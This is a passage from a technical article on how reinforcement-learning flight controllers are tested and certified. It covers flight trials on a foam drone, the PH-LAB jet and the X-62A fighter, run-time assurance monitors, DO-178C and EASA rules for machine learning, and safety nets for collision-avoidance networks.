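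The correction is valid only if the real trials are a fair sample of the conditions in service. A tester who flies only on calm days measures the simulator's bias only in calm air. The large batch must also draw its conditions with the same frequencies as the real trials, and every trial must use the same frozen policy and definition of success. Errors in recreating individual trials matter less. If nobody measured the gusts during a landing, the tester can draw them at random in both the copy and the large batch. The copy will then predict that landing less well, which widens the interval but doesn't bias it.

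The tester must also be able to tolerate failures in the real trials, because landings that go wrong in reality but not in the simulator provide the most information for the correction. In the example, 11 of the 100 real landings were unsafe, which may be acceptable for a small drone over a net but not for a rocket.

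## Learned flight controllers allowed onto real aircraft

Several teams have let learned controllers fly real aircraft, from a foam drone to a fighter jet, with far less evidence than approval for service would require. In each case, a human pilot or a conventional autopilot could take over, and the team decided where, when and for how long the controller flew.

### A small drone that lands by stalling

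Researchers at the University of Bristol trained a controller to perch a small fixed-wing drone, a foam trainer aircraft whose wings can sweep forwards and backwards in flight. The drone glides towards its target, then pitches up sharply and stalls on purpose, so that drag slows it almost to a stop. The controller sets how fast to move the wings and the elevator (the tail surface that controls pitch), but it cannot use the motor.

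Each controller was trained with PPO for 40 million steps, or about a million simulated attempts. The reward comes only at the end of an attempt and is the product of five scores that measure errors in position, pitch angle and speed. Each score is close to 1 for a perfect result, so the reward is high only if every error is small. Five scores of 0.7, for example, give a reward of $0.7^5 = 0.17$.

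The baseline controller trained with random winds and gusts. Later versions also trained with sensor noise, small random accelerations, command delays, and varied starting speed and pitch. Some versions had a larger network, received the last four observations instead of one, and used better-tuned PPO settings.

| Training | Average reward in simulation | Average reward in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.099 | 0.006 on one day, 0.008 on another |
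| More random variation only | Above 0.099 | 0.011, or 0.001 without one unusually good attempt |
| More variation, larger network, four observations, tuned settings | 0.175 | 0.044 |
| The same, plus an airspeed reading | 0.178 | 0.036 (eight attempts) |

In flight, the third controller earned a quarter of the reward it earned in simulation, while the baseline earned less than a tenth of its own. The true drop from simulation to flight may be larger, because the simulated figures average five training runs and the team flew only the controller from the best run of each type. The third controller started 40 m from the target and missed it by 14.6 m on average. The baseline missed by 20.8 m on the same day.

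Adding random variation alone did not narrow the gap. The controller with only this change beat the baseline in simulation, but in flight it often pitched up too early, stalled and dropped short. The simulator had not shown this behaviour, so the researchers suspected that its aerodynamic model was missing something. Anyone choosing between the two controllers by simulated reward would probably have picked the one that flew worse.

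The team flew the other changes together, so the flights cannot show which helped most. In simulation, tuning two PPO settings gave the largest single improvement, and random accelerations also helped considerably. Simulating command delays made hardly any difference, perhaps because the delay model left out the time the control surfaces take to move.

A team flying a foam drone in an open area can make most safety decisions itself, without asking a regulator to certify the network. An ordinary autopilot flew the drone around a circuit and gave the network control of the wings and elevator for each attempt. A pilot on the ground launched and landed the drone and could take control at any time.

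The drone attempted its landings on an imaginary ground level in midair. The network started each attempt 5 m above this level, and when the drone reached it, the autopilot took over and tried to recover. The researchers could therefore repeat failed landings without breaking the aircraft, but they did not test the last moments before contact with real ground.

### A business jet with a controller that learns in flight

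Delft University of Technology and the Netherlands Aerospace Centre operate PH-LAB, a Cessna Citation II business jet fitted out for research. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024) report in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft* that a team from Delft and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) flew it with a reinforcement-learning controller. The controller started each trial with no earlier training or information about the aircraft and learned during the flight. The researchers hope such a controller could one day adapt to damage or a fault that nobody had simulated.

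For the first 20 to 25 seconds, the system moves the control surfaces in a set pattern and measures how the aircraft responds. Weiser, Milz and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Testing Advanced Control Functions on a Passenger Aircraft*, give the equations behind the next steps. The controller estimates a local model,

$$\Delta x_{k+1} \approx F\,\Delta x_k + G\,\Delta u_k,$$

where $\Delta x$ is the change in the aircraft's motion and $\Delta u$ the change in its control surfaces. The matrix $F$ describes how one change in motion leads to the next, and $G$ describes the effect of moving the surfaces. For a single control surface, the controller then estimates the future cost of being in state $x_k$ as

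$$x_k^T P x_k = Q e_k^2 + R u_k^2 + \gamma\,x_{k+1}^T P x_{k+1}.$$

Here $e_k$ is the difference between the commanded and actual rotation rate, and $Q$ and $R$ set the penalties for that error and for using the controls. The discount $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later penalties. In flight it was 0.4, so a penalty five steps ahead was weighted at only about 1%. The controller uses reinforcement learning without a neural network. It learns the matrix $P$ and chooses the surface movement with the lowest estimated penalty.

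In *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested the controller in simulation on a detailed model of the aircraft, at three airspeeds and with different learning settings. They also used a search algorithm to find the model errors that most degraded the controller's performance, such as a wrong centre of gravity or a 10% error in the effect of a control surface. They then tuned the controller for that worst case, much as ESA's inquiry board recommended for Schiaparelli.

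The team had listed 15 requirements and checked 11. It did not check performance in turbulence, the quality of the response (such as overshoot), engine failures or handling qualities (how an aircraft feels to its pilot). It had also planned to connect the flight software to a real-time simulation of the aircraft before flying, but the aircraft model was not available in the required form.

These omissions were acceptable partly because the controller had little authority. In each trial it could command either pitch rate or roll rate, while the surfaces for the other axis stayed in their steady-flight positions. The commands came from a computer, not a pilot. None of the trials was a landing, and in those of 2022 and 2023 the aircraft started in steady flight at heights between 2,000 and 3,650 m.

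Delft staff oversaw piloting, technical work and safety. The controller acted through an experimental *fly-by-wire* system, in which a computer moves the control surfaces by electrical command. According to Weiser and colleagues, this system is certified for use with experimental control software within set operating limits. The certification covers the connection between the software and the aircraft, not the safety of any particular controller. The system uses the autopilot's motors and leaves the pilots' controls mechanically linked to the surfaces, so a safety pilot could intervene and fly the aircraft normally.

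Konatala and colleagues list 36 trials and mark 29 as meeting the specification.

| Campaign | Trials | Met specification | What went wrong in the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 8 | 4 | Two learned inverted model values, one oscillated and one left level flight |
| August 2023 | 13 | 12 | One left level flight after too little time to learn |
| December 2023 | 15 | 13 | Two failed when the pilots extended the flaps to 40° and back while the controller was learning |

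An inverted model value means the controller had estimated an effect with the wrong sign, so its correction could make an error worse. The specification was also fairly lenient, and several trials that met it included oscillations.

Results improved from the third trial of August 2023, when the controller began updating its model and its commands together throughout each trial. It then met the specification in all 20 trials with the flaps and landing gear in a fixed position. Even if all 20 had been repeats of the same test, they would show only that the probability of success was at least 0.86, at 95% confidence. When the pilots moved the flaps or gear during a trial, the controller succeeded in four out of six trials, failing in the two with 40° of flap.

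### Why a frozen test does not cover learning in flight

When testers freeze a learned controller, every rollout tests the same network, so the pass rate estimates one success probability. The PH-LAB controller, however, keeps changing as it receives data. It may behave differently after learning in smooth air than after learning in turbulence, and it will change again within the next minute, so approving one saved version would not show that later versions are safe.

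Testers can instead evaluate the whole learning process. Each rollout would start from the same blank state and include the initial surface movements, the learning and the final manoeuvre. The PH-LAB team did something close to this: after each trial, it erased everything the controller had learned. The result would apply only to a controller that an operator also resets between flights. If the controller kept learning from flight to flight, the trials would no longer be independent, and testers would have to include long histories of previous flights.

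A controller trained beforehand avoids this problem, but it depends more on the simulator. *Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (Neumark, 2025), a Delft master's thesis, describes one for the same aircraft. Neumark trained it with SAC to control pitch angle in a simplified simulation, using a network with a memory of earlier readings. Neumark then tested it on a more detailed aircraft model with noisy, biased and delayed sensors and realistic control-surface movement. The memory made it much less sensitive to noise and control-surface behaviour than a network without memory or a conventional linear controller, and more tolerant of delays. The work was preparation for flight tests, and all the results came from simulation.

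### A fighter flown by learned agents

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that has served the US Air Force Test Pilot School for more than two decades. Its computers can change how it responds to the controls, which lets it imitate other aircraft and makes it convenient for testing experimental software. Engineers upgraded the computers in 2022 to run machine-learning models.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) used it to test *agents*, learned controllers that chose manoeuvres in close air combat. The simulation work had started years earlier. In a 2020 DARPA contest, the winning agent beat an F-16 pilot in all five simulated fights. This showed skill in the simulator but was weak evidence of safety, because the agent received exact information about its opponent's position and could not hurt anyone by flying too close.

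DARPA reported 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, during which the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. Because the software kept changing, the flights are not a record of one fixed controller and could not be entered in Jiang and Yang's formula as 21 successes. They show that the team could change the software quickly while keeping the aircraft safe.

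The Air Force clears its own aircraft to fly, so the agents did not need a civil certificate. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to attacks against a crewed F-16. DARPA says the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other, nose to nose, at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have closed that distance in just over a second. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could switch off the agent, but DARPA says they never had to during the dogfights.

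Besides the pilots, the aircraft had a protective system of "safety trips". According to the trade publication The Air Current, this system was proven in the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. The upgrade for machine learning left this core system unchanged, so its record with earlier experimental software was still relevant even though the agents were new.

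The Air Force has also flown learned agents without anyone on board. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes the first such flight on the XQ-58A, a large jet-powered drone, in July 2023. The agents were trained by deep reinforcement learning and received the drone's safety limits as part of their input. Before the flight, engineers used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the hazard analysis method that Senczyszyn and colleagues later adapted for learned drone controllers. An agent may still exceed limits it receives as input, so this input does not replace a separate monitor.

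### How run-time assurance works

Safety trips are an example of *run-time assurance*. A monitor watches the learned controller while it flies and hands control to a trusted backup when the aircraft nears a safety limit. The monitor does not need to know how the neural network works. It repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. Read the aircraft's position, speed and attitude, and the learned controller's next command.
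2. Predict where the aircraft would be if it followed that command until the next check.
3. Work out whether the backup could still recover from there without breaking a limit.
4. If it could, carry out the learned command. If it could not, switch to the backup now, while recovery is still possible.

The third step is the *switching condition*. Suppose an aircraft must stay above a minimum height and is descending at speed $v$. The backup takes $\tau$ seconds to act, then produces a net upward acceleration $a$. Before the descent stops, the aircraft will lose

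$$h = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

An aircraft descending at 50 m/s loses 50 m of height during a one-second delay before the backup acts, and another 125 m while the backup stops the descent with an upward acceleration of 10 m/s². The monitor must therefore switch to the backup at least 175 m above the minimum height, plus a margin for measurement errors. The X-62A's chief test pilot told The Air Current that after a safety trip "things still look like they're going bad initially".

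Too large a margin causes unnecessary switches, which interrupt the mission and carry some risk of their own. Some systems instead blend control gradually. One that engineers tested on VISTA changes the commands of a human pilot or an AI controller only near a limit, such as maximum g-force, an altitude floor or the edge of the permitted area.

The limits become more complicated when aircraft fly together, because a monitor has to check more than altitude. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022), a hazard analysis of a neural-network controller with run-time assurance, includes criteria for the nose-to-tail distance between aircraft and for staying out of jet wash.

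### Less proof for the network, more for the backup

Let $r$ be the chance that the learned controller needs rescuing during a flight, and $m$ the chance that the rescue then fails. Let $f$ be the chance of an unnecessary switch, and $b$ the chance that such a switch leads to an accident. The chance of an accident is at most about

$$rm + fb.$$

Suppose that unnecessary switches are harmless, the learned controller needs rescuing in 5% of flights, and one rescue in 1,000 fails. The accident risk is then $0.05 \times 0.001$, or 1 in 20,000 flights. Testing the learned controller alone would take about 60,000 flights without a failure to support that figure. With run-time assurance, 59 flights without a rescue would support the 5% figure at 95% confidence.

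The rest of the proof concerns the monitor and the backup. Showing by trial alone that at most one rescue in 1,000 fails would take 2,995 rescues without a failure. Engineers can often reduce this number because a simple backup follows written rules that they can inspect and analyse. They can also test the backup in conditions they choose, such as a steep dive, without waiting for the network to cause them.

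The value of $m$ has to come from the situations in which the learned controller gets into trouble. A backup that recovers from 999 in 1,000 gentle dives may do much worse if the network tends to fail in a spin. The monitor also needs reliable measurements. Hakuto-R's software estimated that the lander was at the surface when it was about 5 km up, and a monitor using the same estimate would have been wrong too.

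### Why it helps least near touchdown

At altitude, a backup can give up height to gain time. Landing uses up that height, so every landing reaches a point where the backup can no longer keep the aircraft from touching the ground.

Suppose a lander is descending at 3 m/s, and its backup takes half a second to act and then provides 2 m/s² of upward acceleration. By the formula above, the lander needs 3.75 m to stop. At 1 m/s it needs 0.75 m. A monitor that required the lander to be able to stop before touching the ground would interrupt every landing once the remaining height fell to the stopping distance. In the last few metres, the monitor would have to check whether the backup can still land safely, rather than whether it can avoid the ground.

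The new condition is harder to meet. If the limit for touchdown speed is 1 m/s, the lander descending at 3 m/s needs 3.5 m to slow to that speed, almost as much as it needs to stop. The backup must also correct any tilt and sideways drift within that distance. If the learned controller shuts off the engine 2 m above the ground, the monitor may detect the mistake at once and still be unable to prevent a crash.

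Returning to the earlier example, suppose that four-fifths of the rescues happen high up, where one in 1,000 fails. The other fifth happen in the last few metres, where half of them fail. The accident risk becomes

$$0.04 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.00504,$$

or about 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 20,000. More than 99% of the risk now comes from the last few metres. An approver would therefore need much stronger evidence about the learned controller in this part of the flight, or could require the trusted backup to make the final descent.

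Recovery is even harder for the Bristol drone because it stalls on purpose. With the best controller, it was moving at about 6 m/s when it reached the imaginary ground. To regain its approach speed of 13 m/s by diving, without the motor, it would have to lose at least 6.8 m of height. The tests left room for that dive, which a real landing would not.

In October 2025, researchers at the University of Würzburg used a controller trained by reinforcement learning to turn a small satellite, InnoCube, in orbit. The test is evidence that a network trained in simulation can control a real spacecraft. But a satellite that points the wrong way for a few minutes can usually recover, since it is not about to hit anything, so the test provides little evidence about whether such a network could be trusted to land.

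### Permission to test and permission to operate

A *test permission* lets particular people fly an aircraft within agreed limits to find out how it behaves. *Certification* is a regulator's finding that a design meets the safety rules for its intended use. The test team can choose the weather, keep the controller at a safe height and stop whenever something looks wrong. An airline or delivery company would use the controller routinely, without that team.

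About one in five PH-LAB trials did not meet the specification. The researchers learned from these failures how long the controller needed to identify the aircraft and which flap changes it could not handle, but the same failure rate would be unacceptable in service. Test teams may also change software between flights, whereas changes to a certified design may need new evidence and approval.

The number of flights matters too. At an accident risk of 1 in 20,000 per flight, a programme of 21 flights would have about a 1-in-950 chance of an accident, while a service that made a million flights could expect 50 accidents. A test organisation could reasonably accept the risk of the 21-flight programme with a trained crew, but a regulator should refuse the risk of the million-flight service.

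None of the permissions described here covered routine service. The drone team could practise landings above an imaginary ground, the PH-LAB researchers could control one axis at altitude, and the Air Force could fly its agents with safety pilots and automatic safety trips. Konatala and colleagues reported in 2024 that the FAA had not certified any adaptive flight control system for US national airspace.

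## Certification rules for machine learning in aircraft

Regulators certify conventional flight software for routine service mainly by examining how engineers developed it, rather than how often it fails. By October 2026, neither EASA nor the FAA had finished adapting this certification process to reinforcement learning.

### How regulators certify conventional software

Engineers first work out what would happen if an aircraft function failed. The worst outcome sets the *development assurance level* for the software and hardware that perform the function.

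| Worst outcome | Level | Usual limit for the whole system, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | A | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Hazardous, such as fatal injuries to a few people | B | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| Major, such as a heavy extra load on the crew | C | 1 in 100,000 |
| Minor, such as slightly reduced safety margins | D | 1 in 1,000 |

A mistake in software that lands an airliner in fog could destroy the aircraft, so such software is usually at level A.

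The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, sets 26 objectives at level D and 71 at level A. Engineers break each requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can write code for each one. They must be able to trace every requirement to code and to a test, and all code back to a requirement. They must also show what the software does when inputs are invalid or equipment fails (*What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, Military & Aerospace Electronics).

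For Schiaparelli, one requirement might have been "reject any altitude below zero". A programmer could have written a line or two of code for it, a tester could have entered an altitude of −3.6 km, and an inspector could have checked both. Testers also measure how much of the code their tests run. At level C, the tests must run every statement at least once, and levels B and A have stricter rules.

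The assurance level determines how thoroughly engineers must look for mistakes in the software, and nothing in this process assigns the software a failure rate. The limits in the table apply to the complete system, and engineers use them with measured failure rates for hardware, which breaks at random. Software fails when an input exposes a mistake, and Butler and Finelli showed that nobody can test long enough to measure a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours.

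### Why a neural network does not fit

A landing network with 29 inputs and 18 possible commands, like Chowdhury and Joshi's, would contain 7,250 learned numbers if it had two hidden layers of 64 units. No single number corresponds to a requirement such as "do not shut off the engine 2 m above the ground", because the network's behaviour comes from all the numbers together. The slides for SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a draft standard for machine learning, identify this as a gap in current certification, because engineers can't directly trace a machine-developed design to what the aircraft needs.

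Measuring how much code the tests run doesn't help either. The program that runs a network repeats a few operations, such as multiplying, adding and setting negative results to zero. One simulated landing would probably run every statement, whether the lander touched down gently or crashed. Engineers can still apply DO-178C to that program, but they can't apply it in the usual way to the 7,250 numbers the program reads.

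Certification is more manageable where failures do less harm. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, report that developers have reconciled machine learning with conventional standards up to level C in a few applications, including one that recognises runway signs. They say standard verification methods are insufficient at higher levels.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

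EASA sets out its thinking in concept papers, which have no legal force. Issue 02 of the *Concept Paper* covers machine learning that assists people or works with them. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 in June, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no human present.

Binding requirements come through a separate rulemaking process. EASA's first proposal, NPA 2025-07, responds to the European Union's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

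The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, is a plan for developing methods, and a manufacturer cannot certify a product by following it. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that the FAA also belonged to the group that helped develop EASA's proposal.

ARP6983/ED-324 is a joint project of the industry bodies SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. Its first issue covers only *supervised learning*, in which a model learns from examples, such as runway photographs, that are labelled with the right answer.

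| Text | Status in October 2026 | Systems covered | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 (March 2024) | Non-binding guidance | Machine learning that assists or works with people | Out |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | Non-binding draft, comments closed in August | Adds symbolic AI and advanced automation | In |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Proposal, not yet in force | AI that assists or works with people | Not in Issue 02, on which the rulemaking builds |
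| FAA roadmap (2024) | Plan, with no binding requirements | Distinguishes AI frozen before use from AI that keeps learning | No method of approval |
| ARP6983/ED-324, first issue | Draft industry standard | Supervised learning, frozen before use, up to level C | Out |

The joint standard is late. SAE's first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's page for the committee, *WG-114*, now lists a target of 31 December 2026 for the standard, and June 2027 for a follow-up report on what it lacks for reinforcement learning. After publication, regulators still have to accept the standard as a way of meeting their rules.

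The first issue would not cover a learned landing controller for an airliner, both because of how it was trained and because it would need level A. Designers can sometimes lower the level required for one component by adding an independent component at a higher level, such as a run-time monitor. This would help less with landing, because a backup may be unable to prevent a crash in the last few metres.

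### What regulators want besides a pass rate

In a September conference paper, EASA (2026) lists questions for regulators to ask applicants. Several are about things a pass rate does not address.

**Operational domain.** The applicant has to declare the conditions in which the system may work and the uses that are prohibited. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog guide to the opening chapters of Issue 03, EASA treats this declaration as a partial substitute for traceability. An engineer may be unable to say which rule produced a command, but can check whether the aircraft was inside the declared limits at the time. For Chowdhury and Joshi's rocket, the declaration could exclude strong winds and two-frame command delays, but it would protect the rocket only from the hazards it listed.

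In supervised learning, an inspector can check whether the training data is representative by looking through it, for example to see whether any photographs show snow. In reinforcement learning, the data is generated during training, and the controller's actions affect which states it includes. A lander that learns early to stay upright will get little practice recovering from a steep tilt. The developer therefore needs a record of the states the controller encountered in training and evidence that the simulator was accurate in those states.

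**Generalisation.** Christensen and colleagues say EASA requires a measurable bound on how well a model performs with data it has not seen. One standard bound treats training as a choice among $M$ possible networks. With $n$ independent examples, the true success probability $p$ and the observed success rate $\hat p$ satisfy

$$p \ge \hat p - \sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for all $M$ networks at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. If the 7,250 numbers take 32 bits each, there are $2^{232{,}000}$ possible networks. With $\delta = 0.05$ and a million examples, the bound is 28 percentage points below the success rate in training, which is useless for approval. If the developer freezes the network and tests it on new rollouts, $M$ is 1, and 10,000 rollouts reduce the gap to 1.2 points. Fresh rollouts are therefore much better evidence than the training record, but the bound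 still applies only to conditions drawn from the same distribution.

**Robustness.** EASA asks whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. Engineers often distinguish an *edge case*, with one condition at its limit, from a *corner case*, with several at their limits at once. Ten conditions, each with a high and a low limit, have 1,024 corners. Running 59 rollouts at every corner would take about 60,000 rollouts, which is easy in simulation. With 29 conditions, the total would be 32 billion. A network can also fail in the middle of the range, so passing at every corner would not be enough.

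The mefby guide describes separate requirements for explanations to users and to engineers. A pilot cannot use an explanation for each of 20 commands a second, but could act on a warning that the wind has exceeded the tested limit. Engineers and accident investigators need much more detail. If the aircraft records the network's inputs, they can replay a bad landing and find which measurements changed the network's command, though they may still not learn why training produced that response.

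Once a controller is in service, operators have to notice when its performance gets worse or conditions move away from those in the tests. If they only count failures, it could take hundreds of landings to detect a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%. Tracking touchdown speed can give an earlier warning, since a shift of half a standard deviation would usually be detectable within about 30 landings.

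The guide also mentions *shadow operations*, in which a system runs during real flights to collect data. A learned controller could calculate commands while a pilot lands the aircraft. This would test it on real sensor readings, but the aircraft would not execute its commands, so the data could not show whether they would have led to a safe touchdown.

### Delft's proposal for reinforcement learning

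*Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024) proposes rules specifically for reinforcement learning. The rules would assign each application a level from D to A, based on how much harm it could do and how much authority it has. At level D, a person can make up for the reduced safety margin, while a failure at level A could kill many people. An applicant would have to meet the requirements of the application's level and every lower one, and should choose the higher level if in doubt.

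The requirements cover six areas:

- the learning algorithm, which the applicant must justify;
- the simulated environment, which must respond as the real one would;
- the simulated vehicle, which must be similar enough to the real one;
- the actions, including sequences that are dangerous only in combination;
- the hazards, with safeguards against the worst cases;
- updates, because retraining can produce what is in effect a new model.

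Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish algorithms that store their results in a table from those that approximate them, for example with a neural network. Tables are easier to inspect and often contain the exact best action, but they work only for small problems. If each of Chowdhury and Joshi's 29 inputs had just ten possible values, the table would need $10^{29}$ entries. A realistic landing controller will therefore usually have to rely on approximation, which is less predictable, in an application where a failure could do the most harm.

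A serious objection is that the proposal is strictest where there is the least evidence to support reinforcement learning, and assigning a controller to level A does not produce more evidence. The applicant still has to show that the simulator responds like the real world, and ESA's engineers believed theirs was good enough for Schiaparelli, which crashed. The classification is also open to argument, because Ribeiro and colleagues rate attitude control as highly critical but not autonomous, although an attitude controller normally moves the control surfaces itself.

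The proposal is meant as a first framework to extend with regulators, not a complete solution. Grading lets less dangerous uses, such as crew scheduling, go ahead before the hardest cases are solved. That is a good reason to adopt a graded system, but a manufacturer still would not know what evidence would be sufficient for a landing controller at level A.

### Safety nets that correct a network's mistakes

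Christensen and colleagues work on a problem for which engineers already have the right answers, using the example of collision-avoidance software, which tells a pilot to turn, climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Engineers calculate in advance the best advice for each combination of positions and speeds and store it in a table. For the new ACAS X system, even a heavily reduced table needs more than 2 GB, while a current flight computer may have 512 MB of memory.

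A neural network can imitate the table in much less space, but it gets some entries wrong. A *safety net* stores the correct answers for those entries:

1. Train the network to imitate the table.
2. Run the network on every entry.
3. Save the entries it gets wrong in a second, smaller table.
4. In flight, look in the smaller table first, and use the network only if the current state is not there.

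Let $T(x)$ be the original table's advice for state $x$, $N(x)$ the network's advice, and $E$ the set of entries the network gets wrong. The system's advice is

$$A(x) = \begin{cases} T(x) & \text{if } x \in E, \\ N(x) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

which equals $T(x)$ for every entry in the original table.

Christensen and colleagues tested this on simplified, open-source versions of the software. In the best configurations, the network alone matched at least 97% of the table. The complete system was almost a thousand times smaller than the table for horizontal advice and more than ten times smaller for vertical advice. A 97% match would satisfy a 0.95 target without the safety net. But that percentage counts every table entry equally, so real encounters could fall mostly among the 3% that the network gets wrong.

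The guarantee covers only the states in the table, and a real aircraft is usually between them. Checking the entries for distances of 1,000 m and 1,100 m does not establish what the network will do at 1,050 m. Rounding each measurement to the nearest entry would solve this but would lose some precision. An earlier project instead used mathematical proof to check whole regions between entries. It covered 304,000 regions, but only for one pair of aircraft speeds and one value of the time to closest approach.

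For landing, the harder problem is getting a correct table. Developers often turn to reinforcement learning because they don't have one. A table for a two-dimensional lander must cover at least six quantities, which are two for position, two for speed, the pitch angle and its rate of change. With 50 values for each of the six, it would have 15.6 billion entries. At a million entries a second, a computer could check them all in under five hours. But if the network got 3% of them wrong, the safety net would need almost 2 GB, even at four bytes per entry. A table calculated from a parachute model without area oscillations would also contain bad commands, which the safety net would reproduce exactly.

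Engineers could tabulate a single safety rule instead. They could calculate whether shutting off the engine at each height and descent speed would make a safe landing impossible. A simple program could then check every command against the table and keep the engine on when necessary. With a thousand values for each quantity, the table would have only a million entries. This check would prevent one kind of crash, as long as the height measurement was correct.

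### Where an approval probability could be used

A safety argument divides a broad claim, such as "this aircraft can land itself safely", into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing method for building such arguments to reinforcement learning. Its example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without colliding.

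In such an argument, Jiang and Yang's $q$ could support the claim that the frozen controller meets its success target under the simulated conditions. Manufacturers seeking autoland approval already estimate touchdown risk from simulations, in addition to showing that they developed the software properly. A regulator could accept $q$ as part of this evidence alongside a conventional confidence bound, although the two would rarely disagree.

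The SAE and EUROCAE slides describe a deployed model as either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified", so a $q$ of 0.9645 does not make a controller 96% qualified. The slides also tie safety in machine learning to performance thresholds and accepted errors. The regulator could therefore still use $q$ by setting a success target and a minimum $q$ before testing, and the controller would then either pass or fail.

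A fast simulator can provide enough rollouts to test a modest failure limit, but for a limit of one failure in a billion, any doubt about the simulator's accuracy matters far more than the number of rollouts.

No value of $q$ shows that the simulated winds match the declared domain, that the sensors behave as modelled, or that the controller will cope with a fault nobody simulated. Testers also cannot use $q$ to explain a bad landing or detect a change in service. The value applies only to the network they ran. If the manufacturer later rounds the network's 32-bit numbers to 8 bits to fit it on the flight computer, some commands may change, so the testers will need new rollouts with the smaller version.
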